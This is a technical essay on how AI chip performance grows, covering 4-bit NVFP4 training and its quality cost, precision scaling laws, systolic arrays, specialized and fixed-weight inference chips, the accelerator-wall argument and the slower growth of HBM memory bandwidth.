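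| Chip | Shortest fast format | Operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100, 2016 | FP16 | 0.019 × 10^15 | 0.3 × 10^15 |
| A100, 2020 | BF16 | 0.31 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 |
| H100, 2022 | FP8 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 16 × 10^15 |
| GB200, 2024 | FP4 | 10 × 10^15 | 40 × 10^15 |
| GB300, 2025 | FP4 | 15 × 10^15 | 60 × 10^15 |
| Rubin, 2026 | FP4 | 35 × 10^15 | 140 × 10^15 |

NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* gives the 35 for Rubin as a training figure and 50 for inference.

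The headline gain is much smaller when measured in TPP. From the H100 to the GB300, operations per second rose 7.6x (2.0x a year), but TPP rose only 3.8x (1.6x a year) and FP8 speed only 2.5x (about 1.4x a year). The FP8 rate is close to the long-run growth rate for a fixed format. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measured growth of 36% a year in 16-bit operations, with new formats adding to that.

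### Making eight magnitudes enough

Neural networks contain numbers of very different sizes, and FP4 alone can't represent the full range. Nvidia's NVFP4 format solves this by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor, stored in FP8. The chip divides the block by the scale factor, rounds each result to one of FP4's eight magnitudes, and multiplies by the scale factor after the arithmetic.

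Take this block of made-up weights:

0.90, −0.41, 0.07, 0.22, −0.13, 0.03, −0.58, 0.31, 0.01, −0.02, 0.16, −0.27, 0.05, 0.12, −0.08, 0.44

The scale is the largest magnitude divided by 6, which is 0.15. Dividing by 0.15 and rounding to the nearest magnitude gives the stored values:

6, −3, 0.5, 1.5, −1, 0, −4, 2, 0, 0, 1, −2, 0.5, 1, −0.5, 3

Multiplying by 0.15 recovers an approximation of the original:

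0.90, −0.45, 0.075, 0.225, −0.15, 0, −0.60, 0.30, 0, 0, 0.15, −0.30, 0.075, 0.15, −0.075, 0.45

The largest weight is stored exactly, three small ones round to zero, and no error exceeds 0.04. A second scale for each matrix keeps the block scales within FP8's range. The example assumes that 0.90 is the largest number in the matrix, so the block's scale needs no rounding. Each number takes 4.5 bits, including its share of the block's scale factor.

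The older MXFP4 format is coarser. Its blocks have 32 numbers and its scales must be powers of two, so the scale of 0.15 becomes 0.25. The 0.90 then rounds to 1.00, the magnitude 6 goes unused, and the total squared error on these 16 numbers is about 5.5 times as large.

Outliers are the main danger. If the first weight were 9.0 instead of 0.90, the scale would be 1.5 and twelve of the other fifteen numbers would round to zero. Developers counter this with a random Hadamard transform, a matrix multiplication that takes little compute and spreads each outlier over many numbers. A matching transform on the other operand cancels out the first.

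Rounding to the nearest value always turns 0.03 into zero, and over many training steps such errors push the gradients (the values used to update the model's weights) in a consistent direction. Stochastic rounding instead picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, with probabilities that make the average right. The scaled value of 0.03 is 0.2, which becomes 0.5 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's main report on NVFP4 training, recommends stochastic rounding for gradients only, because it adds noise to everything else.

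The last technique is to use more than 4 bits for some parts of the model. Nvidia keeps about 15% of the linear layers, mostly the final ones, in BF16. Attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, also stays in a wider format, and the master copy of the weights stays in FP32.

These exceptions reduce the speedup. FP4 runs three times as fast as FP8 on a GB300, but if 15% of the arithmetic stays in BF16, the whole job runs only 1.7x as fast as in FP8. Keeping that 15% in FP8 instead would raise the figure to 2.3x. In the MLPerf industry benchmark, 512 GB300 chips using NVFP4 trained a 405-billion-parameter model to the required quality 1.9x as fast as 512 earlier Blackwell chips using FP8.

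### What 4-bit training costs in quality

Researchers measure how much lower precision hurts a model by comparing its loss, the prediction error that training minimises, with that of the same model trained in a wider format. In a 2025 report, Nvidia described training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) in a format narrower than FP8. The model's loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 run's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. Scores on most tests barely changed, with 62.58% against 62.62% for the FP8 run on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge exam. The average coding score fell more, to 56.7% from 59.5%, which Nvidia thinks may be noise.

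*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared the competing recipes on two larger test beds and combined their best parts. The combined recipe cut the gap by 0.24 percentage points on one model and 0.36 on the other, but an 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after about 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits. Recipes that led early often fell behind later, and the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. These results weaken the case for fully 4-bit training from small studies such as *FP4 All the Way* (Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues, 2025), which matched BF16 on downstream tasks with runs of up to 200 billion tokens.

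The largest public test of lower-precision training is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token. Without a full BF16 run for comparison, Nvidia branched short BF16 runs from three checkpoints and measured how much the loss improved.

| Experiment | Model size | Tokens | Loss gap | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | slightly over 1.5% | FP8 |
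| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | BF16 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | checkpoints at 5, 10 and 16 trillion | 0.03% to 0.34% | short BF16 branches |

The last row probably understates how much 4-bit training degrades the model, because a branch of 74 billion tokens may not recover everything lost over trillions of tokens in 4 bits. Nvidia argues that switching to BF16 recovers most of the gap, as in its earlier work. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching a sister model to 8 bits for the last stretch of training improved the loss but did not consistently improve scores on any task.

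An Nvidia experiment gives a rough conversion from loss to compute. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in MXFP4 ended with a loss 2.5% worse than in BF16, compared with 1.5% worse in NVFP4, and the MXFP4 run needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. If closing each percentage point takes 1.36x the tokens, closing a 1.5% gap takes about 1.6x and a 0.3% gap about 1.1x. Dividing the 1.9x speedup by these factors leaves a net gain of 1.2x to 1.7x from FP8 to FP4. The conversion rests on a single model, and the MLPerf figure comes from a run of about an hour, too short for late gaps to appear. Developers who care more about task scores than loss would put the gain nearer 1.9x.

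### Inference, and models with 1-bit weights

Running a trained model in 4 bits is easier than training one in 4 bits, because there are no gradients to keep accurate. NVIDIA converted the Nemotron 3 Ultra weights to NVFP4 after training and matched BF16 accuracy on nearly every benchmark. The model shrank from 1,121 to 352 gigabytes, a factor of 3.2 rather than 4, because the scale factors take space and several kinds of layer stayed in 8 or 16 bits.

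Microsoft's BitNet goes much lower, restricting each weight to −1, 0 or +1, which takes log2(3) = 1.58 bits. According to the *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025), a 2-billion-parameter version trained on 4 trillion tokens matches leading full-precision models of its size. Independent comparisons are less favorable. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter BitNet averaged 50.2% accuracy on seven tests, against 55.0% for Pythia, an older 16-bit model of similar size. The paper's own 1-bit model reached 57.0%, though it started from weights already trained at higher precision. Pythia remained ahead on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

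Models with one- or two-bit weights take less memory to store, but not much less computation to run. Their activations (the values that flow between layers) usually have eight bits. The *VibeVoice-ASR-BitNet Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech-recognition model that stores its ternary weights in 2 bits, so it reads an eighth as much weight data as it would in FP16. The software unpacks the weights to 8-bit integers before multiplying. The model's input and output layers had to stay at 6 bits. BitNet's training also updates a master copy of the weights in BF16, so ternary weights save far less in training.

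### Fewer bits act like fewer parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at 3 to 16 bits and found a simple pattern. Lowering the precision raises the loss about as much as removing some of the model's parameters. With the same number of bits P for weights, activations and attention, the effective number of parameters is

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

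N is the actual number of parameters and γ is a constant fitted to the data. The expression in brackets is close to 1 at 16 bits and falls faster and faster as P shrinks, so removing the first few bits does little harm, but each further bit removed does more.

If training cost is proportional to N × P, the same budget covers twice as many parameters at half the bits. The best precision is the point below which further cuts lose more effective parameters than the savings can buy. Kumar and colleagues put it at 7–8 bits, regardless of budget. Below 4 bits, a model would need more than four times as many parameters to reach the same loss.

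"Scaling Laws for Precision" found that a model trained in 16 bits and then quantized to fewer bits loses more quality the more data it was trained on per parameter. Past some point, extra training makes the quantized model worse.

The study's reach is limited because its largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, its fits used integers instead of floating-point numbers, and only the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, ran in low precision. Better training methods soon changed the optimal precision. In *QuEST* (2025), training was stable even with 1-bit weights and activations, but 4 bits worked slightly better than 3 and better than any higher precision.

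Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, extended the law to the backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about two-thirds of training arithmetic. In their version, lowering precision in the forward pass acts like using a smaller model, and lowering it in the backward pass acts like training on less data. The compute that FP4 saves can make up for both losses, and they concluded that FP4 might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3.

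The newest work, *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026), disputes that a larger model or dataset can always make up for the loss from lower precision. It adds two error terms that stay constant as the model and dataset grow. One source of such error is a weight that keeps jumping between two rounded values without settling on the better one. The paper's law predicted held-out runs more accurately than Castro's, with up to 11 times less squared error.

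If the rounding-error terms are real, the best precision rises with the training budget, because the rest of the loss shrinks and the rounding error does not. Assuming that FP4 runs 3x as fast as BF16 and FP8 1.8x, Kim and colleagues find that training should switch from FP4 to FP8 in the forward pass at about 10^20 FLOP and in both passes at about 5 × 10^22. Nvidia puts frontier training runs at tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP, or more than 10^25 FLOP, so by this estimate 4-bit training is already the wrong choice for the largest models.

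That conclusion requires extrapolating the law by a factor of at least 50,000 to reach the frontier, because the largest run behind it used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. A GB300 also runs FP4 at 6x the speed of BF16, which would push the switch to larger budgets. Nemotron 3 Ultra had used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP by its 16-trillion-token checkpoint, and its gap was no larger then than at 5 trillion tokens. A constant error of about 0.3% would fit that result, but it would be small compared with the gain in speed.

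*Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether low precision shrinks the effective model or adds a fixed error. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) finds that low precision need not create a floor on accuracy in a simplified model of training with stochastic rounding.

Four-bit arithmetic is safer in the backward pass than in the forward pass. On a 430-million-parameter model, Kim and colleagues found that using NVFP4 in the backward pass raised the loss by 0.3–0.7%, compared with 0.9–1.2% in the forward pass. Castro and colleagues estimate with a cost model that using FP4 only in the backward pass gives a 1.5x speedup over FP8, compared with 2x for using it throughout.

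### What is left

Hardware for 4-bit training exists, so moving from 8 bits to 4 mostly depends on adoption. The net gain is the 1.2x to 1.7x estimated above.

Going from 4 to 2 bits would at most double speed again, and the gain would probably be smaller. An FP4 multiplication needs only four digit products, so there is little left to remove. The chip still has to add up the results in a wide format, apply the scale factors and move the data, and none of that work shrinks with the square of the fraction's width. With an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, memory traffic would fall from 4.5 to 2.5 bits per number, a factor of 1.8. On present evidence, the loss in quality would cancel most of the gain in training, as *QuEST* found at 3 bits. Inference has more to gain because it can mix widths. *Few Bits, One Law* (2026) works towards 2-bit weights with 4-bit activations, but it does so by fine-tuning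 models first trained in full precision.

A number needs at least one bit, which leaves at most one more doubling after that. Spread over ten years, these gains are small beside the 1.33x a year in Dally's breakdown:

| What succeeds by the mid-2030s | Total gain over FP8 training | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 only | 1.2–1.7x | 1.02–1.05x |
| FP4, then 2 bits with no loss of quality | 2.4–3.4x | 1.09–1.13x |
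| FP4, 2 bits, then 1 bit with no loss of quality | 4.8–6.8x | 1.17–1.21x |

The first row is the most likely for training, and the third would require results that nobody has come close to achieving at scale. All three are one-time gains, because growth from this source stops once a developer trains in the shortest number format that works.

Forecasts also have to avoid counting the gain from lower precision twice. A trend in TPP excludes the benefit of halving the bits, so a forecast based on TPP can add one of these rows. A trend in FP4 operations per second already includes the first row for buyers whose models train well in FP4.

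## Specialized chip designs

Once AI developers have moved to 4-bit numbers, shorter formats will bring little further gain. Further gains from chip design will then have to come from using less energy and chip area for everything except arithmetic. Designers have already made most of those reductions for matrix multiplication. On the estimates below, a chip like the H100 could do at most 2.5 to 4 times as much arithmetic on the same power, and only if moving data took no energy.

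### What a general processor spends its energy on

A general-purpose processor (CPU) multiplies two lists of numbers in a loop. For each pair, it fetches and decodes instructions, loads the two numbers, multiplies them, adds the product to a running total, increases a counter, checks whether the list has ended, and jumps back to the start of the loop. Only the multiplication and addition contribute directly to the result. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) uses this loop to explain why chipmakers add instructions that handle many numbers at once.

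General-purpose processors spend most of their energy on work other than arithmetic. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020) reports that adding two 32-bit integers takes 0.063 picojoules on a 28 nm process, while a complete add instruction on an ARM processor of that generation takes over 250 picojoules, about 4,000 times as much. The extra energy goes to handling instructions, guessing which way the program will branch, reordering work so that slow steps don't hold up fast ones, and moving numbers through caches and registers (small on-chip memories). Even a simple processor that does no reordering spends over 90% of its energy on such overhead.

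Matrix instructions spread the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. Nvidia's V100 GPU of 2017 introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of FP16 numbers in one instruction, with 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Dally and colleagues estimate that arithmetic takes 77% of that instruction's energy, and 87% in an 8-bit version that multiplies 8 × 8 matrices. A chip that only multiplied matrices could therefore do at most 1.30x as many operations per joule as the FP16 instruction, or 1.15x as many as the 8-bit one. These limits are close to the 1.2x that Dally's later figures imply. Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, so he has an interest in showing that GPUs are nearly as good as dedicated chips.

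### One matrix multiplication in a systolic array

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do most of their arithmetic in systolic arrays, which are grids of simple cells that each multiply, add and pass numbers to their neighbours. For example, suppose a 2 × 2 array has to multiply a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a weight matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

The chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. The inputs then enter from the left. The top row receives 1 and then 3. The bottom row starts one cycle later and receives 2 and then 4. Each cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds the total arriving from above, and sends the new total down and the input to the right.

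| Cycle | Top left (weight 5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = **19** | |
| 3 | | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = **43** | 6 + 2 × 8 = **22** |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4 × 8 = **50** |

The results leave at the bottom of the array, giving a product with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A processor working on one pair at a time would load 16 numbers for the eight multiplications. The array loads each of the eight numbers once and needs no separate instruction for each multiplication. In a 256 × 256 array, each input read from memory is used in 256 multiplications and moves only to the next cell between them.

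The cells are idle half the time in this example, because the array takes a while to fill and drain. If k rows of input pass through an n × n array, the cells are busy for this share of the cycles:

k / (k + 2n − 2)

For a 256 × 256 array, utilization is 33% with 256 rows of input and 89% with 4,096. Designers avoid much of the loss by feeding in the next matrix before the previous one has drained, but small or oddly shaped matrices still leave cells unused.

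### Why chips fall short of their peak

Idle cells are one of several reasons why training reaches only about 30% of peak speed on Nvidia's GPUs, by SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb. A more basic limit is the supply of data. *The Configuration Wall* (2025) adds a further one, the time that the host processor spends writing settings into the accelerator before each task, when neither chip does useful work. Delivered speed is then at most the smallest of three quantities:

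- the peak speed
- memory bandwidth × operations per byte read
- configuration bandwidth × operations per byte of settings

Every option a designer adds makes a chip useful for more programs but also lengthens its settings, so flexibility can slow the chip even when the arithmetic circuits are unchanged.

When a chatbot writes an answer, memory bandwidth is the tightest limit. For each token, a dense model uses every weight once, for one multiplication and one addition. With 8-bit weights, that is two operations per byte read, while Google's Ironwood needs about 630 to reach its peak speed. With a single user, the chip would therefore run at 0.3% of its peak. With 100 users at once, it could reach 32% because each weight it read would be used for all of them. Memory bandwidth limits prompt processing less because the model handles many tokens together.

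Memory bandwidth therefore limits how fast any one user gets an answer. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, which occupy 8 gigabytes in 8-bit form. Ironwood reads memory at 7.3 trillion bytes a second, so it could read all the weights about 900 times a second. Without techniques that guess several tokens ahead, one user could get at most about 900 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

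### From GPUs to chips that run one model

**GPUs** have general programmable cores alongside their tensor cores, so they can run new kinds of neural network layers without new hardware. But buyers also pay for chip area that sits idle during matrix multiplication.

**TPUs and Trainium** leave out most of that silicon, but the efficiency gain has been modest. Dally and colleagues compare Nvidia's T4 GPU with Goya, a dedicated inference chip from Habana, on an image-recognition model. Goya processed 150 images per joule and the T4 about 71, but they attribute the gap to the type of memory because the two chips' arithmetic was almost equally efficient. The results of SemiAnalysis's 2026 test of Google's seventh-generation TPU reflect differences in price as well as design, as does Epoch AI's estimate that Trainium2 has 4.4 times the H100's performance per dollar. Epoch AI's estimate uses peak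 specifications and the price Amazon pays its suppliers.

**Sparsity hardware** skips multiplications by zero. Dally and colleagues describe EIE, a research chip for networks in which only 10–30% of the weights are not zero. It stores only those weights, compressed to a thirtieth of the original size, so most networks of the time fitted in on-chip memory. The memory that records where the non-zero weights belong takes up about 20% of the chip's area and power. The work is also spread unevenly across the processing units, which would be busy only half the time without a queue in front of each one. With queues, they are busy 90% of the time. Nvidia's fixed pattern, which keeps two of every four weights, applies the same idea with less overhead.

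**Inference chips with large on-chip memory** ease the memory bandwidth limit by keeping the weights in SRAM next to the arithmetic units. Groq is the best-known maker. But SRAM takes up a lot of space. TSMC's N2 process fits 38 megabits per square millimetre, so an 800 mm² die containing only SRAM would hold 3.8 gigabytes, slightly less than Llama 3.1 8B needs at 4 bits per weight. Larger models have to be split across dozens or hundreds of chips.

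**Wafer-scale chips** avoid some of that spreading by not cutting the wafer into dies. Cerebras's WSE-3 has 57 times the area of an H100, 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory (Willison, 2024, *28th August 2024*). Cerebras claims 969 tokens a second on a Llama model with 405 billion 16-bit weights. Those weights fill 810 gigabytes, so keeping them all on-chip would take at least 19 wafers.

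**Fixed-weight chips** build the model into the circuit. In February 2026, the Toronto company Taalas announced the HC1, which runs only Llama 3.1 8B, though users can adjust the model with small add-on weights. The chip uses no HBM or advanced packaging.

heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* collects the speeds that different chips reach on this one model.

| Chip | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured it |
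|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 (GPU) | about 230 | Nvidia |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis, independent |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis, independent |
| Cerebras (wafer-scale) | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis, independent |
| Taalas HC1 (fixed weights) | about 17,000 | Taalas |

heise online got almost 16,000 from Taalas's public chatbot, so the speed looks real. The quality is lower than on a GPU, because the HC1 stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits.

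The table gives speeds for one user, which don't measure the cost of computation. A GPU serves many users at once and produces far more tokens in total than the table shows. At 17,000 tokens a second, the HC1 does about 0.27 × 10^15 operations a second (two for each of 8 billion weights per token). An H100 running at 30% of its FP8 peak does 0.6 × 10^15. Taalas does not state whether the HC1 can serve several users at full speed at once. If it can't, it does less arithmetic than a GPU die of the same size. Its advantages are that it responds faster, uses less power, and needs neither HBM nor the packaging that HBM requires.

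GPU makers have treated specialized chips as additions to their own. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion and unveiled a Groq-based processor in March 2026. AMD and Cerebras plan a joint system in which AMD's GPUs process the prompts and Cerebras's wafers generate the answers. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

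### The accelerator wall

The best-known argument that specialization will soon run out comes from Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*. They wanted to know how much of the progress in specialized chips came from better design and how much from having more and better transistors. They used the data sheets of 2,613 CPUs and GPUs to model what a chip's process, size, power and clock speed would give without any change in design. Dividing the two gives what they call the chip specialization return:

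specialization return = total gain / gain from transistors

Bitcoin-mining chips show most clearly that specialized chips have improved mainly through better transistors rather than better designs. Between the first and the best of these chips, speed per square millimetre rose 510x. Transistors account for a factor of 307, leaving a factor of 1.7 from design. The large gain from design came earlier, from the one-time move from CPUs to dedicated chips. Video-decoding chips became up to 64 times faster, but the fastest used their transistors less efficiently than the oldest. Between the 65 nm and 16 nm generations of GPUs, frame rates rose up to 16x, and design contributed a factor of 1.0 to 1.6.

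Fuchs and Wentzlaff give two reasons why specialized chip designs yield only small gains once transistors stop improving. A fixed task such as Bitcoin's hash function has only so many good hardware layouts. Performance on a parallel task such as graphics improves mainly by adding processing units, which need more transistors. Assuming 5 nm would be the last process, they projected that graphics chips would get at most 2.5x faster and 1.7x more energy-efficient.

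Neural networks were the exception in Fuchs and Wentzlaff's data. The return from specialization for two image-recognition networks reached 6x within a few years on FPGAs, which are chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. The researchers expected this return to level off as the field matured.

Nvidia's own transistor counts allow a rough test of that expectation. The last column below shows each chip's TPP divided by its number of transistors, with the P100 set to 1.

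| Chip | Transistors, billions | TPP, 10^15 | TPP per transistor, P100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100, 2016 | 15 | 0.3 | 1 |
| V100, 2017 | 21 | 2 | 5 |
| A100, 2020 | 54 | 5 | 5 |
| H100, 2022 | 80 | 16 | 10 |
| GB200, 2024 | 208 | 40 | 10 |
| GB300, 2025 | 208 | 60 | 15 |
| Rubin, 2026 | 336 | 140 | 21 |

Total processing performance (TPP) rose about 460x in ten years. Transistor counts rose 22x and work per transistor rose 21x, so design contributed about as much as added transistors, and the predicted limit on gains from design had not been reached by 2026. The prediction fits the details better, because work per transistor rose only in steps, each tied to a change in the circuits, and stayed flat in between. The largest step came with the first tensor core. Work per transistor did not rise with the A100 or the GB200, and from the H100 to the GB300, FP8 speed rose 2.5x while transistor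 counts rose 2.6x.

The table also overstates the gains from chip design in two ways. Its gains include higher clock speeds, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff would attribute to transistors. Part of the rise since 2024 also comes from shorter number formats, for which TPP does not fully correct. The GB300's increase came from a one-time replacement of its 64-bit circuits.

"The Accelerator Wall" assumed that 5 nm would be the last process, but TSMC now makes N2 chips in volume. The limit it predicts therefore comes later, but the argument is unchanged because it concerns the gains that remain once transistors stop improving.

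### What specializing costs

A specialized chip has to recover its design cost from fewer buyers than a general-purpose chip. Dally and colleagues calculated that for a genome-sequencing chip, an old 40 nm process with low design costs was the cheapest choice at 100,000 genomes, and a 16 nm version paid off only at about a million. They prefer to add a specialized instruction to an existing processor, because the hardware for that instruction is hundreds to thousands of times simpler than the memory system, links and controls around it.

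Taalas spent $30 million on the HC1 with a team of 24, which is very little for a chip with 53 billion transistors. If a wafer costs $10,000 and yields 39 working dies, each die probably costs about $260. The design cost would add $3,000 per chip if Taalas made 10,000 chips, and $300 if it made 100,000.

A Blackwell chip costs $6,400 to produce and does about 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 30% of its FP8 peak. To match that production cost per operation with the HC1, Taalas would have to make about 33,000 chips for this one model. It would have to make about 5,000 to match the cost per operation at the $35,000 that customers pay for a Blackwell chip. The calculation leaves out the HC1's circuit board, its server, any profit for Taalas and the loss of quality. It also overstates the number of chips needed for later models, which can reuse most of the design.

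Time is the harder problem because each new model needs a new chip, which takes about two months according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). The HC1 appeared about a year and a half after Llama 3.1, the model it runs, which was old by then. Conventional accelerators take years to design, so their makers have to guess what models will look like when the chips are finished. The two networks in Fuchs and Wentzlaff's FPGA data date from 2012 and 2014, and a chip tuned to those networks' small image filters would be of little use for today's language models.

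Size is another obstacle for fixed-weight chips. The HC1 uses about 6.6 transistors per weight. At that rate, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, would need 3.6 trillion transistors, or about 70 chips of the HC1's size. Only a tenth of its parameters are active for any one token, so most of that silicon would be idle unless many users kept it busy. Moving to the denser N2 process would roughly halve the silicon area needed.

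### How much is left

At its peak FP16 speed, an H100 uses 1.4 picojoules per multiply-add. By Google's 7 nm figures, a BF16 multiplication uses 0.21 picojoules, and the addition uses 0.11 if the chip keeps its running totals in BF16 or 0.38 if it keeps them in FP32. Arithmetic therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the H100's energy. This share is lower than Dally's 77% because it counts the energy of the whole chip, including memory, links, wiring and leakage.

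A chip that used power only for arithmetic could do 2.5 to 4 times as many calculations with the same power. No digital design will reach that limit, because moving numbers to the circuits also takes energy. Darwin, the genome chip that Dally and colleagues built, used 26,000 times less energy per step than a CPU, but the calculation took only 0.3 of the 3.1 picojoules used in each step. Writing a result to a small memory took the other 2.8.

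Chip area looks like a much looser limit than energy. Dally and colleagues give an area of 3,600 square micrometres for a 64-bit multiplier at 14 nm. Scaling by the number of digit products gives about 155 square micrometres for an FP16 multiplier. An H100 running at 1.8 billion cycles a second needs about 280,000 of these to reach its peak, and together they would cover 43 mm² at 14 nm, or 5% of the die. Adders would raise that figure, and the H100's newer process would lower it. There is room for many more multipliers, but ten times as many would draw 1.6 to 2.9 kilowatts on their own, in a chip rated at 700 watts.

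The full 2.5x to 4x gain from specialized designs, spread over ten years, would be 1.10x to 1.15x a year. Designers would more plausibly achieve half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, or 1.05x to 1.07x a year. Part of this gain overlaps with the gain from placing memory closer to the processor, so a forecast that combined the two would count the overlap twice.

Raising utilization in training from 30% to 60% of peak would double the delivered computation without new silicon, equivalent to another 1.07x a year over a decade. So far utilization has fallen, with Blackwell reaching a smaller share of its peak than the H100's generation did.

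Fixed-weight chips avoid part of the energy limit because a circuit that multiplies by a known constant is simpler than a general multiplier and never has to fetch the weight. Taalas claims a tenth of the power and a twentieth of the cost of GPU inference, but heise online notes that no third party has checked the company's performance figures. Even if the figures are accurate, the gain is limited to inference, because training changes every weight at every step, and to models that stay in service long enough to justify a dedicated chip.

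## Memory, packaging and 3D stacking

Most of an H100's energy goes to work other than arithmetic, much of it moving data. Designers who want more computation per watt therefore have to bring memory and logic closer together, either in larger packages or by stacking dies. Stacking fits more transistors in a package without making any of them cheaper, so it improves price-performance only through savings elsewhere in the system and better use of each die. For training, the estimates below together give a one-time gain of about 1.4x to 1.7x. Inference could gain more because it depends more on memory.

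### Why memory limits speed

Memory bandwidth matters most in decoding, when a model generates its answer one token at a time. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, explain that arithmetic often limits prefill, when the model processes the prompt. According to *FengHuang* (2025), the model Qwen3 reads roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP in decoding as in prefill.

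*MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for AI infrastructure, estimates the time for a step as the longer of two times. Leaving out software losses, the formula is

time = max(FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s, bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth)

An H100 does 989 trillion FP16 operations a second and reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second from HBM. Suppose it runs a model with 30 billion weights in FP16. Each weight occupies two bytes and requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token requires reading 60 gigabytes and doing 60 billion FLOP. The reading takes 17.9 milliseconds and the arithmetic 0.06 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are busy for 1/295 of the time. Engineers call the ratio of peak speed to memory bandwidth, here 295 FLOP per byte, the chip's ridge point.

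Sharing each pass through the weights among many users has limited benefit, because the chip must also read each user's KV cache, a record of the conversation so far, for every new token. If each cache takes half a gigabyte, the weights and 32 users' caches fill 76 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, leaving room for only eight more users. Reading those 76 gigabytes takes 22.7 milliseconds per step, while the arithmetic takes 1.9 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are still idle more than 90% of the time. Software can use some of this idle capacity to reduce memory reads. *XQuant* (2025), for example, recomputes parts of the cache instead of storing them.

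Training resembles prefill and loses less time to memory than decoding does. A 2021 Nvidia analysis, described in *「銅配線はまだ重要か? 答えはYesだ」 NVIDIA CEOジェンスンが語った2028年ロードマップとNVLink 8の衝撃* (大原, 2026), attributed 28–30% of the running time of deep-learning programs to limited memory bandwidth. Unlimited bandwidth would therefore have made them about 1.4x as fast, compared with about 1.05x for scientific computing. The analysis predates today's chatbots, so it offers little evidence about decoding.

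### HBM has grown more slowly than FLOP/s

An HBM stack is a pile of DRAM dies on a base die, with vertical copper connections through the silicon. The table uses Ma and Patterson's figures for the maximum speed and capacity of each generation. The last column, TPP divided by bandwidth in bits per second, is the number of operations a chip must do on each number it reads to keep its circuits busy, whatever the number format.

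| HBM generation | Nvidia chip | Gigabytes per second per stack | Gibibytes per stack | Stacks per chip | Operations per number read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, 2016 | V100 | 307 | 8 | 4 | 200 |
| HBM2E, 2019 | A100 | 461 | 24 | 5 | 270 |
| HBM3, 2022 | H100 | 819 | 24 | 5 | 490 |
| HBM3E, 2023 | Blackwell (GB200) | 1,254 | 48 | 8 | 500 |
| HBM4, 2026 | Rubin | 2,048 | 64 | 8 | 1,070 |

From the V100 to Rubin, bandwidth per chip rose 13x, or 1.33x a year, while TPP rose 70x, or 1.60x a year. Ma and Patterson found a similar gap between 2012 and 2022, when the bandwidth of Nvidia's GPUs rose 17x, also 1.33x a year, while their 64-bit speed rose 80x.

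Real chips differ from these maximums. The H100's actual bandwidth is about a fifth lower, which raises its operations per number to about 600. Rubin may do better than the table suggests. HBM4 has twice as many data pins as HBM3E but runs each one at 8 gigabits a second instead of 9.8. At HBM3E's pin speed, Rubin would need about 870 operations per number.

HBM has improved, but Ma and Patterson report that its price rose by a factor of 1.35 between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to make. The price of ordinary DRAM fell by about half over roughly the same period. Ma and Patterson expect the two prices to keep diverging despite the general surge in memory prices in 2026. DRAM density is also growing more slowly, with a fourfold gain now taking more than ten years instead of three to six.

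If the price per unit of bandwidth stayed constant, memory costs would grow as fast as bandwidth. The B200's $2,900 of HBM would become about $50,000 per chip after ten years of bandwidth growth at 1.33x per year. That would make it hard for designers to close the gap between memory bandwidth and arithmetic performance just by buying more HBM.

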